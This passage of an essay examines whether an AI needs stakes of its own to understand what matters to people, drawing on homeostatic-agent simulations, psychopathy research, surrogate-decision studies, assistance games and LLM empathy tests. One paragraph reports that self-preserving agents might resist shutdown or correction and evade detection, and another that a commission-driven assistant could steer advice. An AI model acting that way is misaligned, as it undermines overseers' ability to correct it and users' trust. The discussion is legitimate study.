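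A stronger reason comes from enactivism itself. If all understanding is a living thing's way of making sense of its surroundings, a system with no needs can't make sense of anything, including Mara's fear. This would close the gap, but it would also mean that the assistant doesn't understand train timetables, chess or long division, so there would be nothing special about understanding another agent's stakes. Someone who allows that a machine could understand a timetable needs a different reason, one that shows what a being without stakes would miss about stakes in particular.

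Haugeland's stories suggest that, unlike a timetable, embarrassment and grief involve a threat to the person's sense of who they are. So perhaps an observer needs a self to understand an injury to someone else's. This version of the premise is more plausible. But as with pain, knowing how an injury feels is different from knowing how bad it is, and the stories don't show that an observer must be vulnerable to the same injury to know how bad it is.

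People also don't seem to understand others better when they have more at risk themselves. A passenger about to miss her flight is unlikely to notice that the woman behind her in the queue is crying. This counts against the idea that vulnerability itself explains understanding, though understanding may still require having at least something to lose.

### Machines that look after themselves

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio published a design for machines that have something to lose. It is based on homeostasis, the process that keeps conditions such as body temperature within the range that supports life. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that the machine would treat certain internal variables as representing its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would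 restore it. According to *Artificial consciousness*, a review of work on ethical machines, Man and Damasio think such a system could acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its own behaviour, similar to feelings in living things.

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others argued that machines need something to lose in order to be safe. Most work on artificial empathy had taught machines to identify people's feelings and respond suitably. Christov-Moore's group thought cognitive empathy without affect would promote sociopathic behaviour, and that machines should be made artificially vulnerable so they could have affect as well. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must plan and act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

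The comparison with sociopaths gives considerable support to opponents of the stakes requirement. A sociopath is dangerous partly because he can tell what would hurt people. If a machine with only cognitive empathy is like him, it already partly understands what is at stake for others but lacks a reason to protect them.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a later paper by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), also makes a claim about understanding. It defines a terminal state as one from which an agent can reach no other state. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that damage to its senses, limbs or decision-making makes such a state more likely. To stay out of terminal states for a long time, an agent should keep its options open. The paper measures this with empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence what happens next.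 In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to a known result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. With four possible results, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a terminal state, every action has the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The paper then argues from self-preservation to care in several steps:

1. A vulnerable agent that wants to last must learn what causes what, including how its own body might fail.
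2. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it must also learn what they can do and how reliable they are.
3. Cooperation often leaves everyone with more options than conflict, so keeping the others in good condition becomes useful.
4. The agent controls its own body only imperfectly, so the line between itself and a reliable partner is blurred, and it may come to treat the partner as part of itself.

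Step 2 gives an agent with needs a reason to learn about others. But engineers can supply that reason in another way, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did by training ToMnet to predict agents whose success made no difference to it. Step 3 leads an agent to care only about those who are useful. Mara's father, just out of surgery, would not widen anyone's options, and an agent that had reasoned only this far might be quick to abandon him. Step 4 is meant to extend care to those who aren't useful, but it too starts with reliable, coordinated partners, and he is neither reliable nor coordinated while he is frightened and coming round from an anaesthetic.

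### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether simulated agents with needs would help each other. They based the first simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot feed itself. Each agent's energy is High or Low. At each step, High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent eats. A run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps.

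The Possessor has a "drive", which measures how far it is from the state it should be in, and it earns reward by reducing that drive. Its drive is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when its energy is High and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 when it is Low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, each in 20 runs of up to 2,000 steps. One knew and cared only about its own energy. Another could also see the Partner's energy, which they called cognitive empathy. A third couldn't see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive counted as part of its own, which they called affective empathy:

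D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The last version had both the information and this coupling.

In the first two versions, the Possessor rarely passed food, and runs stayed short. The two coupled versions kept both agents alive for much longer. In the coupled version where the Possessor couldn't see the Partner's energy, it passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. When it could see the Partner's energy, it was better at passing food when the Partner was Low. The same division appeared in a setup where the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and in another where both agents moved freely and could feed each other.

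The failure of the agent with only cognitive empathy is not very surprising. As Yoshida and Man point out, eating is always the best choice for a Possessor interested only in its own energy, because passing food puts it at risk of hunger. Even perfect information about the Partner's need couldn't change which action earned the most reward, so the agent's selfishness doesn't show whether it understood that need.

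The result also weakens the argument that vulnerability leads to care. All four Possessors had needs of their own, but the only two that helped were those whose designers had added the Partner's needs to their drives. In the version with free movement, an agent could have an accident and depend on the other to bring it food, yet no helping emerged without that coupling. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that their argument is about agents that plan far ahead, which these agents did not do. Their training discounted each later step by 1%, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one, while each agent could expect an accident only about once in 2,000 steps.

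Yoshida and Man did not test a Possessor with coupling but no needs of its own. Such an agent would be like the guardian angel, with the first term removed from the equation, and it would still have reason to feed the Partner. In this simulation it would also give away all its food and run down its own energy, which would end the run, but an agent such as a travel assistant wouldn't have this problem because it doesn't need to eat. Without this test, the experiments can't show that an agent's own vulnerability contributes to its helping.

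### Learning to read a partner

In the first study, some agents received the Partner's state directly. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) made the Possessor infer it. Each agent now had an outward "expression", a list of five numbers produced from its energy by a fixed formula that was the same for both. The Possessor could observe its own energy and expression, so it could train a decoder to infer energy from expression and then apply it to the Partner's expression. This is a simple form of what Goldman describes, in which someone uses their own state to understand another's.

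The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of squares, with 95% confidence intervals. In the table's first and last rows, the agent received the decoded estimate of the Partner's energy as information.

| Version of the Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the Partner only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
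| Information and coupling | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Training the decoder made little difference to the agent that only received information, because it still had no reason to help. Among agents that had both information and coupling, those that had learned to read the Partner kept the pair alive more than twice as long as those that hadn't. So motivation and accurate reading both mattered, and the designers could vary them separately. Oddly, coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and its readings were close to arbitrary. Yoshida and Man could not fully explain this effect, which did not appear in the simpler food-sharing game.

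This is the closest these experiments come to testing understanding, and it gives the stakes requirement some support. The Possessor learned to recognise hunger in another agent from changes in its own energy. An agent with no energy level would have had no examples of its own, but it could have learned from examples of other agents, as ToMnet did. The decoder also learned only to turn five numbers into one, and nothing in it represented why running out of energy was bad for the Partner.

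### When its needs conflict with ours

The decoder worked because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way, which people and machines don't do. A machine that had learned about distress from its own overheating or shortage of memory would have little basis for interpreting Mara's silence, and might misread it with some confidence. *Why care resists coding*, a paper on medical AI, lists projection and misrecognition among the risks of empathy even between people. The gym-goers' thirst influenced their judgements about lost hikers, who shared that need. A machine's needs would overlap with ours much less, so giving it needs could add a source of error that a system without needs would avoid.

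A vulnerable machine might also put itself first. With the coupling Yoshida and Man used, a hungry Possessor reduces its drive by about 2.9 when it feeds itself and by about 1.5 when it feeds a hungry Partner, so if both are hungry, eating brings the greater immediate reward. Designers could raise the weight on the Partner, but they would then be relying on that weight to protect people from the machine's own needs.

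Shutdown is the most serious case, because an agent that tries to stay out of terminal states will try above all to avoid being switched off for good. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. They also expect an agent that has learned how much can't be undone to be cautious about drastic actions, but it has most reason to be cautious about its own shutdown. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection, which is a problem only if the threat gives it something to lose.

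The argument against conflict is also weakest when one agent doesn't depend on the other, which is where it matters most. Christov-Moore and colleagues think that restricting others is often self-defeating when agents depend on one another. Mara depends on her assistant to get to Leeds, but it might not depend on her for anything. Programming it to need her would give it a reason to keep her as a customer, and it might then recommend the flight that required the most help with rebooking.

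Man and Damasio's proposal could also create a machine that suffers. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. If Man and Damasio's internal variables only influenced what a machine did, Véliz would say that it still didn't know what pain was. If the variables made it capable of suffering, engineers would have exposed it to harm in order to get better advice about flights.

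## Whether concern is needed to notice what matters

Mara mentions a parent's upcoming operation to her assistant while talking about something else, and later asks it only for a cheap flight the night before. The assistant could book the cheapest ticket, despite a tight connection, because it never considered the connection and the operation together. It could do this even if it knew plenty about both and would probably advise against the connection if she asked directly.

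A defender of the stakes requirement can therefore concede that a system that cared about nobody might be able to answer any question about what was at stake for Mara, but argue that it might not think to raise the question itself. A friend who cares about Mara already has the operation on her mind, so she worries as soon as she sees the late arrival time.

A pharmacy's computer can warn, without being asked, that two medicines are dangerous together, even though it cares about no one. But it checks only the combinations that someone has listed, and nobody could list everything in a person's life that might make a cheap flight a bad idea. People notice such things without a list. If they notice because they care, those who care little about others should notice less.

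### Considering other people without being told to

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes low empathy, impulsiveness and a readiness to manipulate people. Researchers often measure it with a checklist scored out of 40, and usually count people who score 30 or more as psychopathic. Psychopathic people have stakes of their own, so studying them can show whether noticing what matters to others requires concern for them, but not whether it requires having anything at stake.

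In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched videos of emotional interactions between hands. The researchers also had participants take part in similar interactions, to find the brain regions involved in experiencing them. When participants simply watched the videos, those regions responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group. The difference became much smaller when the researchers told participants to feel with the people in the videos.

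A later experiment found something similar with a wider range of emotions. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, showed unpleasant pictures to 67 offenders, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. When these 15 just watched, they had weaker responses than the others in most of the brain regions involved in emotion. When they tried to increase their emotional response, without being told how, activity rose in several of those regions.

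Shane and Groat point out that Meffert's offenders may have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without sharing it. Either thinking harder about the pain or sharing it would help someone notice it, but brain activity alone can't show that the offenders understood it better. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls that interpretation somewhat speculative for the same reason.

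Other scans conflict with these results. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 prisoners pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The 37 most psychopathic men responded typically when they imagined the accident happening to themselves, but not to someone else. The instructions may explain the difference, since people can imagine an accident happening to someone else without trying to feel with them. Spontaneous responses are not always weak, either. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, violent scenes produced stronger responses in psychopathic offenders than in healthy people, including in the insula.

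In 2018 Lindsey Drayton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in prisoners' behaviour. They used a task in which participants see a figure in a room with dots on the walls. According to *EEG correlates of egocentric and altercentric biases in forensic cases*, people take longer to say how many dots they themselves can see when the figure can see a different number, even though the figure's view is irrelevant to the question.

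Psychopathic prisoners did not show this interference, and those who showed less of it had more assault charges. But they could report the figure's view accurately when that was their task (Medical Xpress, 2018). Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, said psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts only when they have a specific goal.

Mara would benefit from something like interference, even though it sounds like a fault. She needs an assistant that can't compare fares without also considering her father's operation.

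However, the interference may have little to do with other minds. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* found no interference in a simpler version of the task. It also describes an experiment in which a picture of a desk fan interfered about as much as a picture of a man, perhaps because both direct attention to one side. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* reports contrary evidence. In one study, a human figure interfered more than an arrow or a two-coloured block. In another, White participants spontaneously took the view of a White figure more often than that of a Black one. This fits the idea that people more readily notice how things look to those they care about, although racial bias is not the same as lack of concern.

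Psychopathic people may also do slightly worse when asked about other people's minds. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found a correlation of −0.126 between psychopathic traits and scores on tests of mindreading, which means the traits account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. The typical study had only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect this small, so a single study that finds no difference is weak evidence that the ability is intact. A study would need about 388 people to have an 80% chance. One of the tests in Drayton's study compared 22 psychopathic prisoners with 28 others.

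If a lack of concern makes people overlook others, the most callous people should be the least inclined to consider other points of view. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* measured concern and perspective-taking with questionnaires, and psychopathic traits with the psychopathy checklist. Men with more callous and manipulative traits reported less concern for others. After controlling for concern, these traits were not linked to being less inclined to take others' perspectives, but impulsive and antisocial traits were. This counts against a simple connection between not caring and not noticing, but the questionnaires relied on the men's descriptions of themselves, and habitually manipulative men may not have answered truthfully.

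The causation could also run the other way, and failing to notice other people's points of view could help keep psychopathic people callous. *Thinking about Others' Minds* reports a suggestion by Drayton and colleagues that ignoring those points of view lets psychopathic people avoid the emotional consequences of hurting others.

The studies somewhat support the claim that people with little concern consider others less unless they have a reason to. They also suggest that an instruction can be that reason, as it was when researchers told SM, the woman without an amygdala, to look at people's eyes.

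Mara's assistant could have a standing instruction to check, before booking anything, whether anything she has said makes the cheapest option a bad one. Nobody would have to foresee her surgery to write that instruction. It would be easy to follow within one conversation but harder across several years of messages, any of which might bear on a flight. An assistant that raised them all would be unbearable, so it would have to judge which ones involved a serious loss. Her friend has to make the same judgement and could get it wrong despite caring about Mara.

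### How well relatives know what patients want

Doctors often have to treat people who can no longer say what they want. If the patient hasn't named someone to decide for them, the law in most US states directs doctors to a relative or other surrogate, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates usually know the patient well and care deeply about them, so if concern makes people better at judging what someone else would want, surrogates should predict the patient's choices accurately.

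*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 studies that tested 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imaginary situations, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates succeeded about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned.

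Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Applying the rule requires no concern for the patient, but the rule was based on surveys of people who cared very much about what happened to them.

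Surrogates can predict a patient's choice accurately while knowing little about that particular patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who were asked about treatment after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have done slightly better. When the choice was whether to join a certain kind of clinical trial, surrogates did no better than chance.

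The evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found no improvement. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussion seems only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values.

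Concern may even lead surrogates away from the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on what the patient would have preferred. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of the 26 surrogates interviewed said they wouldn't use a tool that predicted the patient's choice, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

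A daughter who wants doctors to resuscitate her father may know that he would refuse. She may still understand his stakes, which include what is good for him as well as what he wants. But this can't fully excuse the surrogates in the 2006 review, because the researchers had asked them to predict the patients' wishes rather than decide for them.

These studies show that concern and long acquaintance don't guarantee accuracy, but concern could still help. Few of the studies had a comparison group that knew the patient equally well and didn't care. Several studies have found doctors less accurate than surrogates, but doctors also know the patient less well.

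Researchers have since proposed more elaborate predictors. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler for a statistical model that would use characteristics such as age, education and religion. More recent proposals would adapt a language model to the patient's own messages and other digital records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends this approach, noting that often no option is medically best and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks.

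Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's wishes are in the records, people can read them directly, and if they aren't, the model's answer will at best reflect what similar people want while seeming to be based on knowledge of the individual. But the objection assumes that someone knows where to look. Mara's message about the operation contains what the assistant needs to know, and the difficulty is realising that it matters to a request for a cheap flight.

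*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, published in June 2026, says that research had not yet shown whether AI systems predict patients' preferences better than relatives do. It adds that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, which limits how accurately any person or system can predict them.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests something closer to Mara's case. It gave models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet medical cases with a sentence about the patient's values, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. It recorded separately whether the models acknowledged those values and whether the values influenced their recommendations. A model could acknowledge the values without acting on them, like an assistant that says it hopes the operation goes well and then books the late flight. Because the sentence came immediately after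 the case, even a perfect result wouldn't show that a model would remember a passing remark and see why it was important.

### Whether understanding people leads to caring about them

If concern helps with noticing what matters, a machine might acquire concern just by learning to model people well. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that something like this happens in mammals. A brain can't experience every situation, so it learns to predict how rewarding situations are from its representations of them. A baby's representation of getting a hug probably resembles its representation of someone else getting one. The prediction of reward may then carry over, so that the other person's hug seems good too.

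Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the brain would soon correct this mistake. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but the first bite will correct that expectation if it is wrong. Similarly, other people's lunches never fill my stomach, so a brain that learns from its own rewards will learn to value its own lunches and not other people's, unless a mechanism evolved to prevent this correction.

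Byrnes accepts that people simulate one another by default, but denies that this automatically gives them a motive to help. A reader objected that imagining someone in an unpleasant situation is itself unpleasant. Byrnes answered that a sociopath who sees a man get punched may briefly think of being punched himself, but will realise that the punch won't hurt him and carry on with his day. Another reader described imagining an opponent's dismay after a sudden comeback in a game and being delighted by it.

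A further objection is that young animals depend on others, so they might learn to value the well-being of those around them. Byrnes doubts that this learned value would last. As a child he learned that driving was dangerous and forbidden for him, but when he was old enough he started driving without hesitation. If children valued their parents' health only because they depended on it, we would expect them to stop valuing it when they could support themselves.

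Byrnes's argument about motivation also bears on noticing what matters. One of his readers pointed out that people can avoid the discomfort of imagining others' feelings by not thinking about them, which has almost no downside when the others have no power. A mind might be able to simulate Mara very well but have no reason to start.

Whether learning corrects the mistake depends on what rewards the learner. Someone else's lunch stops seeming good to a learner because it never brings the learner a reward. If a machine were rewarded only when things went well for Mara, learning would strengthen its interest in her.

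### A machine whose only objective is Mara's

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a machine of this kind in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They treat helping someone as a game, now usually known as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Since its reward depends on θ, it does better by finding out what the person wants.

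Suppose the assistant has inferred, as in the earlier calculation, that there is a probability of 0.85 that arrival time matters most to Mara and 0.15 that price does. It can book an early flight or a late one, with these rewards for both of them:

| Flight | If arrival matters most | If price matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | −2 |
| Late | −20 | 3 |

The expected reward from booking the early flight without asking is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−2) = 8.2. The late flight would give 0.85 × (−20) + 0.15 × 3 = −16.55, so the assistant should book the early one if it can't ask. If it knew the answer, it would book the early flight when arrival mattered most and the late one when price did, for an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 3 = 8.95. Asking is therefore worth 8.95 − 8.2 = 0.75, assuming Mara knows the answer and gives it truthfully. The assistant should ask if the time and annoyance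 involved would reduce the reward by less than that.

With these numbers the assistant already expects to book the early flight, and asking helps only by revealing that she would rather save the money. The result is different for an assistant that overlooked the operation and gave arrival time a low probability of mattering most:

| Probability that arrival matters most | Best flight without asking | Value of asking |
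|---|---|---|
| 0 | Late | 0 |
| 0.02 | Late | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | Late | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | Early | 2.50 |
| 0.85 | Early | 0.75 |

Asking is worth twice as much when the probability that arrival matters most is 0.05 as when it is 0.85. At 0.05, the assistant would otherwise book the late flight, which would mean a loss of 30 if arrival did matter most. An assistant that failed to notice the operation could therefore still avoid the worst outcome, because it would ask about anything that would be very bad to get wrong. It needs to know that people sometimes have urgent reasons to arrive on time, but it doesn't need to work out Mara's reason.

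This calculation gives an assistant no reason to ask about arrival time if the assistant assigns zero probability to its mattering, or has never considered that it might. Noticing what matters depends partly on thinking of the right possibilities, but the game starts with a set of possibilities already specified.

That set of possible goals can be very large. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work had used about ten goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, whereas its own environment had about 10^400. Nobody could list that many individually, so the set may include goals that no designer specifically thought of. But the designers still decide what kinds of goal it contains. If they left out wanting to be with a frightened parent, more calculation would not add it.

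How Mara usually behaves also affects what the assistant should infer from her request. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the machine's beliefs depend on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. Suppose that before her request, the probability that arrival matters most to her is 0.85, and that she would mention a deadline 60% of the time if it did, and never if price mattered most. If she doesn't mention one, the probability falls to 0.34 / 0.49, or about 0.69, and the value of asking rises to about 1.5. But if she thinks she has already told the assistant about the operation, her silence is much weaker evidence that price matters most.

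People and assistants can also adapt to each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which both players learn, and gives efficient methods for finding strategies close to the best they could have used together. Over several trips, Mara might learn to mention her deadlines and the assistant learn when to check for one.

### Whether the objective gives the machine a stake

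If the assistant's objective is a lasting desire for Mara's good, then, like the guardian angel, it has a stake in how things go for her. It would meet the concern requirement without needing anything for itself, unlike the agents that Yoshida and Man simulated. The argument that machines can't understand people because they have no stakes would then fail.

But the objective may not amount to concern. On Frankfurt's account, caring about Mara includes wanting to go on caring about her, and nothing in the definition of an assistance game makes the machine want that. If an engineer replaced Mara's rewards with another customer's, the assistant could serve the new customer just as diligently without regarding the change as a loss, whereas a friend who cared much about Mara could not.

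If the objective isn't a stake, however, the game counts against the stakes requirement in another way. A machine with nothing at stake could still work out that Mara might lose something important, ask her about it and book the right flight. Concern would then be unnecessary for predicting and acting well, even when acting well means raising a question nobody has asked.

A defender could reply that Mara's stake enters the calculation as the number −20, and that the assistant doesn't understand why missing the morning is so much worse than wasting some money. This is a reasonable objection to calling the calculation full understanding, because the calculation would be the same if −20 stood for a missed football match. The assistant would need more knowledge to explain the number, and might need something beyond knowledge to appreciate it, but it can see that it should ask without either.

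The source of the rewards also matters to Mara. If the airline paid the assistant a commission and the assistant aimed to earn as much as possible, it could have the same information about her father and make the same inferences, but it would ask about Saturday morning only if her answer might increase its commission.

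## How language models read what matters to people

A language model has no father to worry about, and on the usual view nothing can go well or badly for it. If it could still understand what was at stake for Mara, the stakes requirement would seem to be false. But its success would be hard to interpret, because models learn from text by people who had a great deal at stake, and some writers think the models have acquired stakes of their own. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model can misjudge Mara for reasons unrelated to stakes, such as how its developers trained it or what she forgot to mention.

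### Tests of emotional understanding

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The tests include questions such as whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his company. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%.

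| Test | What test-takers choose | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion someone most likely felt | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions someone felt in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in difficulty | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What they would think when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
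| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What they would do when a colleague or client was upset | 75% | 45% |

The models' lead is widest on the last two tests, where people answer what they would think or do themselves. Someone who admits that they would blame their boss loses points, even if they know that blaming him won't help. On the regulation test, random answers would score 50% on average, so people's 56% may reflect how they cope with being upset more than what they know about it. On the two tests about what someone else felt, the models still led by a large margin, 18 points.

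The questions for three of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. But memory can't easily explain how ChatGPT-4 wrote 105 new scenarios for the same tests, with answers, because human raters found no close match among the originals for 88% of them. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62% on the original questions and 63% on the new ones. Scores differed more on individual tests. On the stories about mixed emotions, people chose the correct answer 68% of the time for the original stories, but chose the answer ChatGPT-4 considered correct 47% of the time for the new ones. The new questions may have been harder, or ChatGPT-4 may have been wrong.

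Alfonso is fictional, so the right answers to the test come from experts or from theories about what people typically feel. A model could therefore get full marks by knowing about people in general. The questions also put everything relevant in one short paragraph and list the possible answers, whereas Mara's assistant would have to remember a remark from earlier in the conversation and think of the danger by itself. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real situations are more ambiguous than their tests, and that researchers need to find out how well models use what someone said earlier.

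Models have also done well on tests of mindreading. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on some of these tests, and another in which it did as well as adults at following nested beliefs, such as what Mara thinks her father believes she wants. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which trivial changes to such problems made models fail. These results all come from models that developers have since replaced, and they are better evidence of whether a model can follow beliefs than of whether it can tell what matters to someone.

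Newer tests score different abilities separately. *AttuneBench* (2026) measured how well 11 models followed a person's feelings through a conversation, inferred their behaviour, predicted their preferences and wrote replies. A model's rank on one of these abilities was a poor predictor of its rank on the others. The assistant that was best at noticing Mara's dread might therefore be mediocre at predicting whether she would pay another £80 to avoid it, and that prediction matters more when the assistant is choosing her flight.

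*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) found a similar split in nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Models that excelled at recognising emotions often failed to stay coherent and empathetic throughout an interaction. *HEART* (2026) compared people and models in conversations about emotional problems. Some models seemed more empathetic than the average person, but they relied on a warm, fluent style, while people used a wider range of strategies and inferred more from the context.

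*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave models standard psychological tests of empathy. The models did well on cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy. We would expect these results from an observer that works out feelings without sharing them, but they are weak evidence that models are such observers. If a test asks a model about its own feelings, the answer may depend on what its developers trained it to say about itself.

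### Feeling understood

Most studies of AI empathy measure how a reply makes someone feel or how it seems to an onlooker. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts asking for support. Independent raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that raters preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders.

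People still tend to choose empathy from a human when they can. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then picked a card from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI" and read a reply written by that source. The AI replies came from GPT-4o.

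In the first experiment, 152 people chose the human deck 57% of the time, but rated the AI replies almost a point higher on a seven-point scale. Two experiments with students gave similar results, although the AI's advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the human replies came from crisis responders and others selected for their skill. In the last experiment, 148 people described situations from their own lives. They asked for a human reply 58% of the time, but again rated the AI replies slightly higher. However, about a quarter of the people in the first and last experiments chose AI most of the time.

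Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. Participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, which counts against one possible explanation, that people value empathy because the effort behind it shows that they matter to the other person. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people may accept a less empathetic reply from someone who knows them as an individual. Mara might prefer a clumsy message from her friend to a beautiful one from her assistant, even if the assistant understood her better, because she wants her friend to care about her.

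The ratings don't show which of them understood Mara better, because participants judged whether a reply was compassionate and whether it made them feel comforted, cared for or validated. A reply can do all this and still be wrong about the person's stakes. If the assistant assured Mara that her father would understand her arriving late, she might feel much better and miss the only morning that mattered. A warning about the connection could be accurate and make her feel worse. A reply that follows a template can also comfort very different people, much as a horoscope can seem to describe anyone who reads it.

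Even questions that mention understanding may not measure it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed 641 people advice for a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. Raters agreed more strongly that the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee" when GPT-4 had written the advice (4.08 out of 5) than when a person had (3.56). But the friend was imaginary, so there was no emotional state to detect, and the advice was based on little more than how long the relationship had lasted and what the trouble was. The researchers had also selected the 50 AI texts and 50 human texts that seemed most human to earlier raters, so neither set was typical.

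One earlier study came closer. According to Wenger and colleagues, participants in a 2024 experiment described a complex situation in their lives, received a reply from an AI or a person, and rated how accurate it was and how understood they felt. The AI's replies were rated higher on both. People are good at judging whether a reply has got their feelings right, but worse at judging stakes they don't know about. If Mara doesn't know that the hospital admits patients at six, she could sincerely rate a reply as accurate even though following it would make her miss her father.

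In a better test, Mara would first rank what she would least like to lose. An assistant and a friend, given the same information, would then predict her ranking. Someone who knew about hospitals could check whether she had overlooked anything. Nobody would need to rate how empathetic the predictions sounded.

Sounding empathetic and being empathetic can differ in people as well as in machines. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) compared 968 people's descriptions of their own empathy with how well they expressed empathy in conversation. Self-reported trait empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how well people expressed it, and people consistently overestimated how well they had done. If concern doesn't reliably produce good messages even in people, an assistant's good messages are poor evidence that it is concerned.

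### Warm models that agree too much

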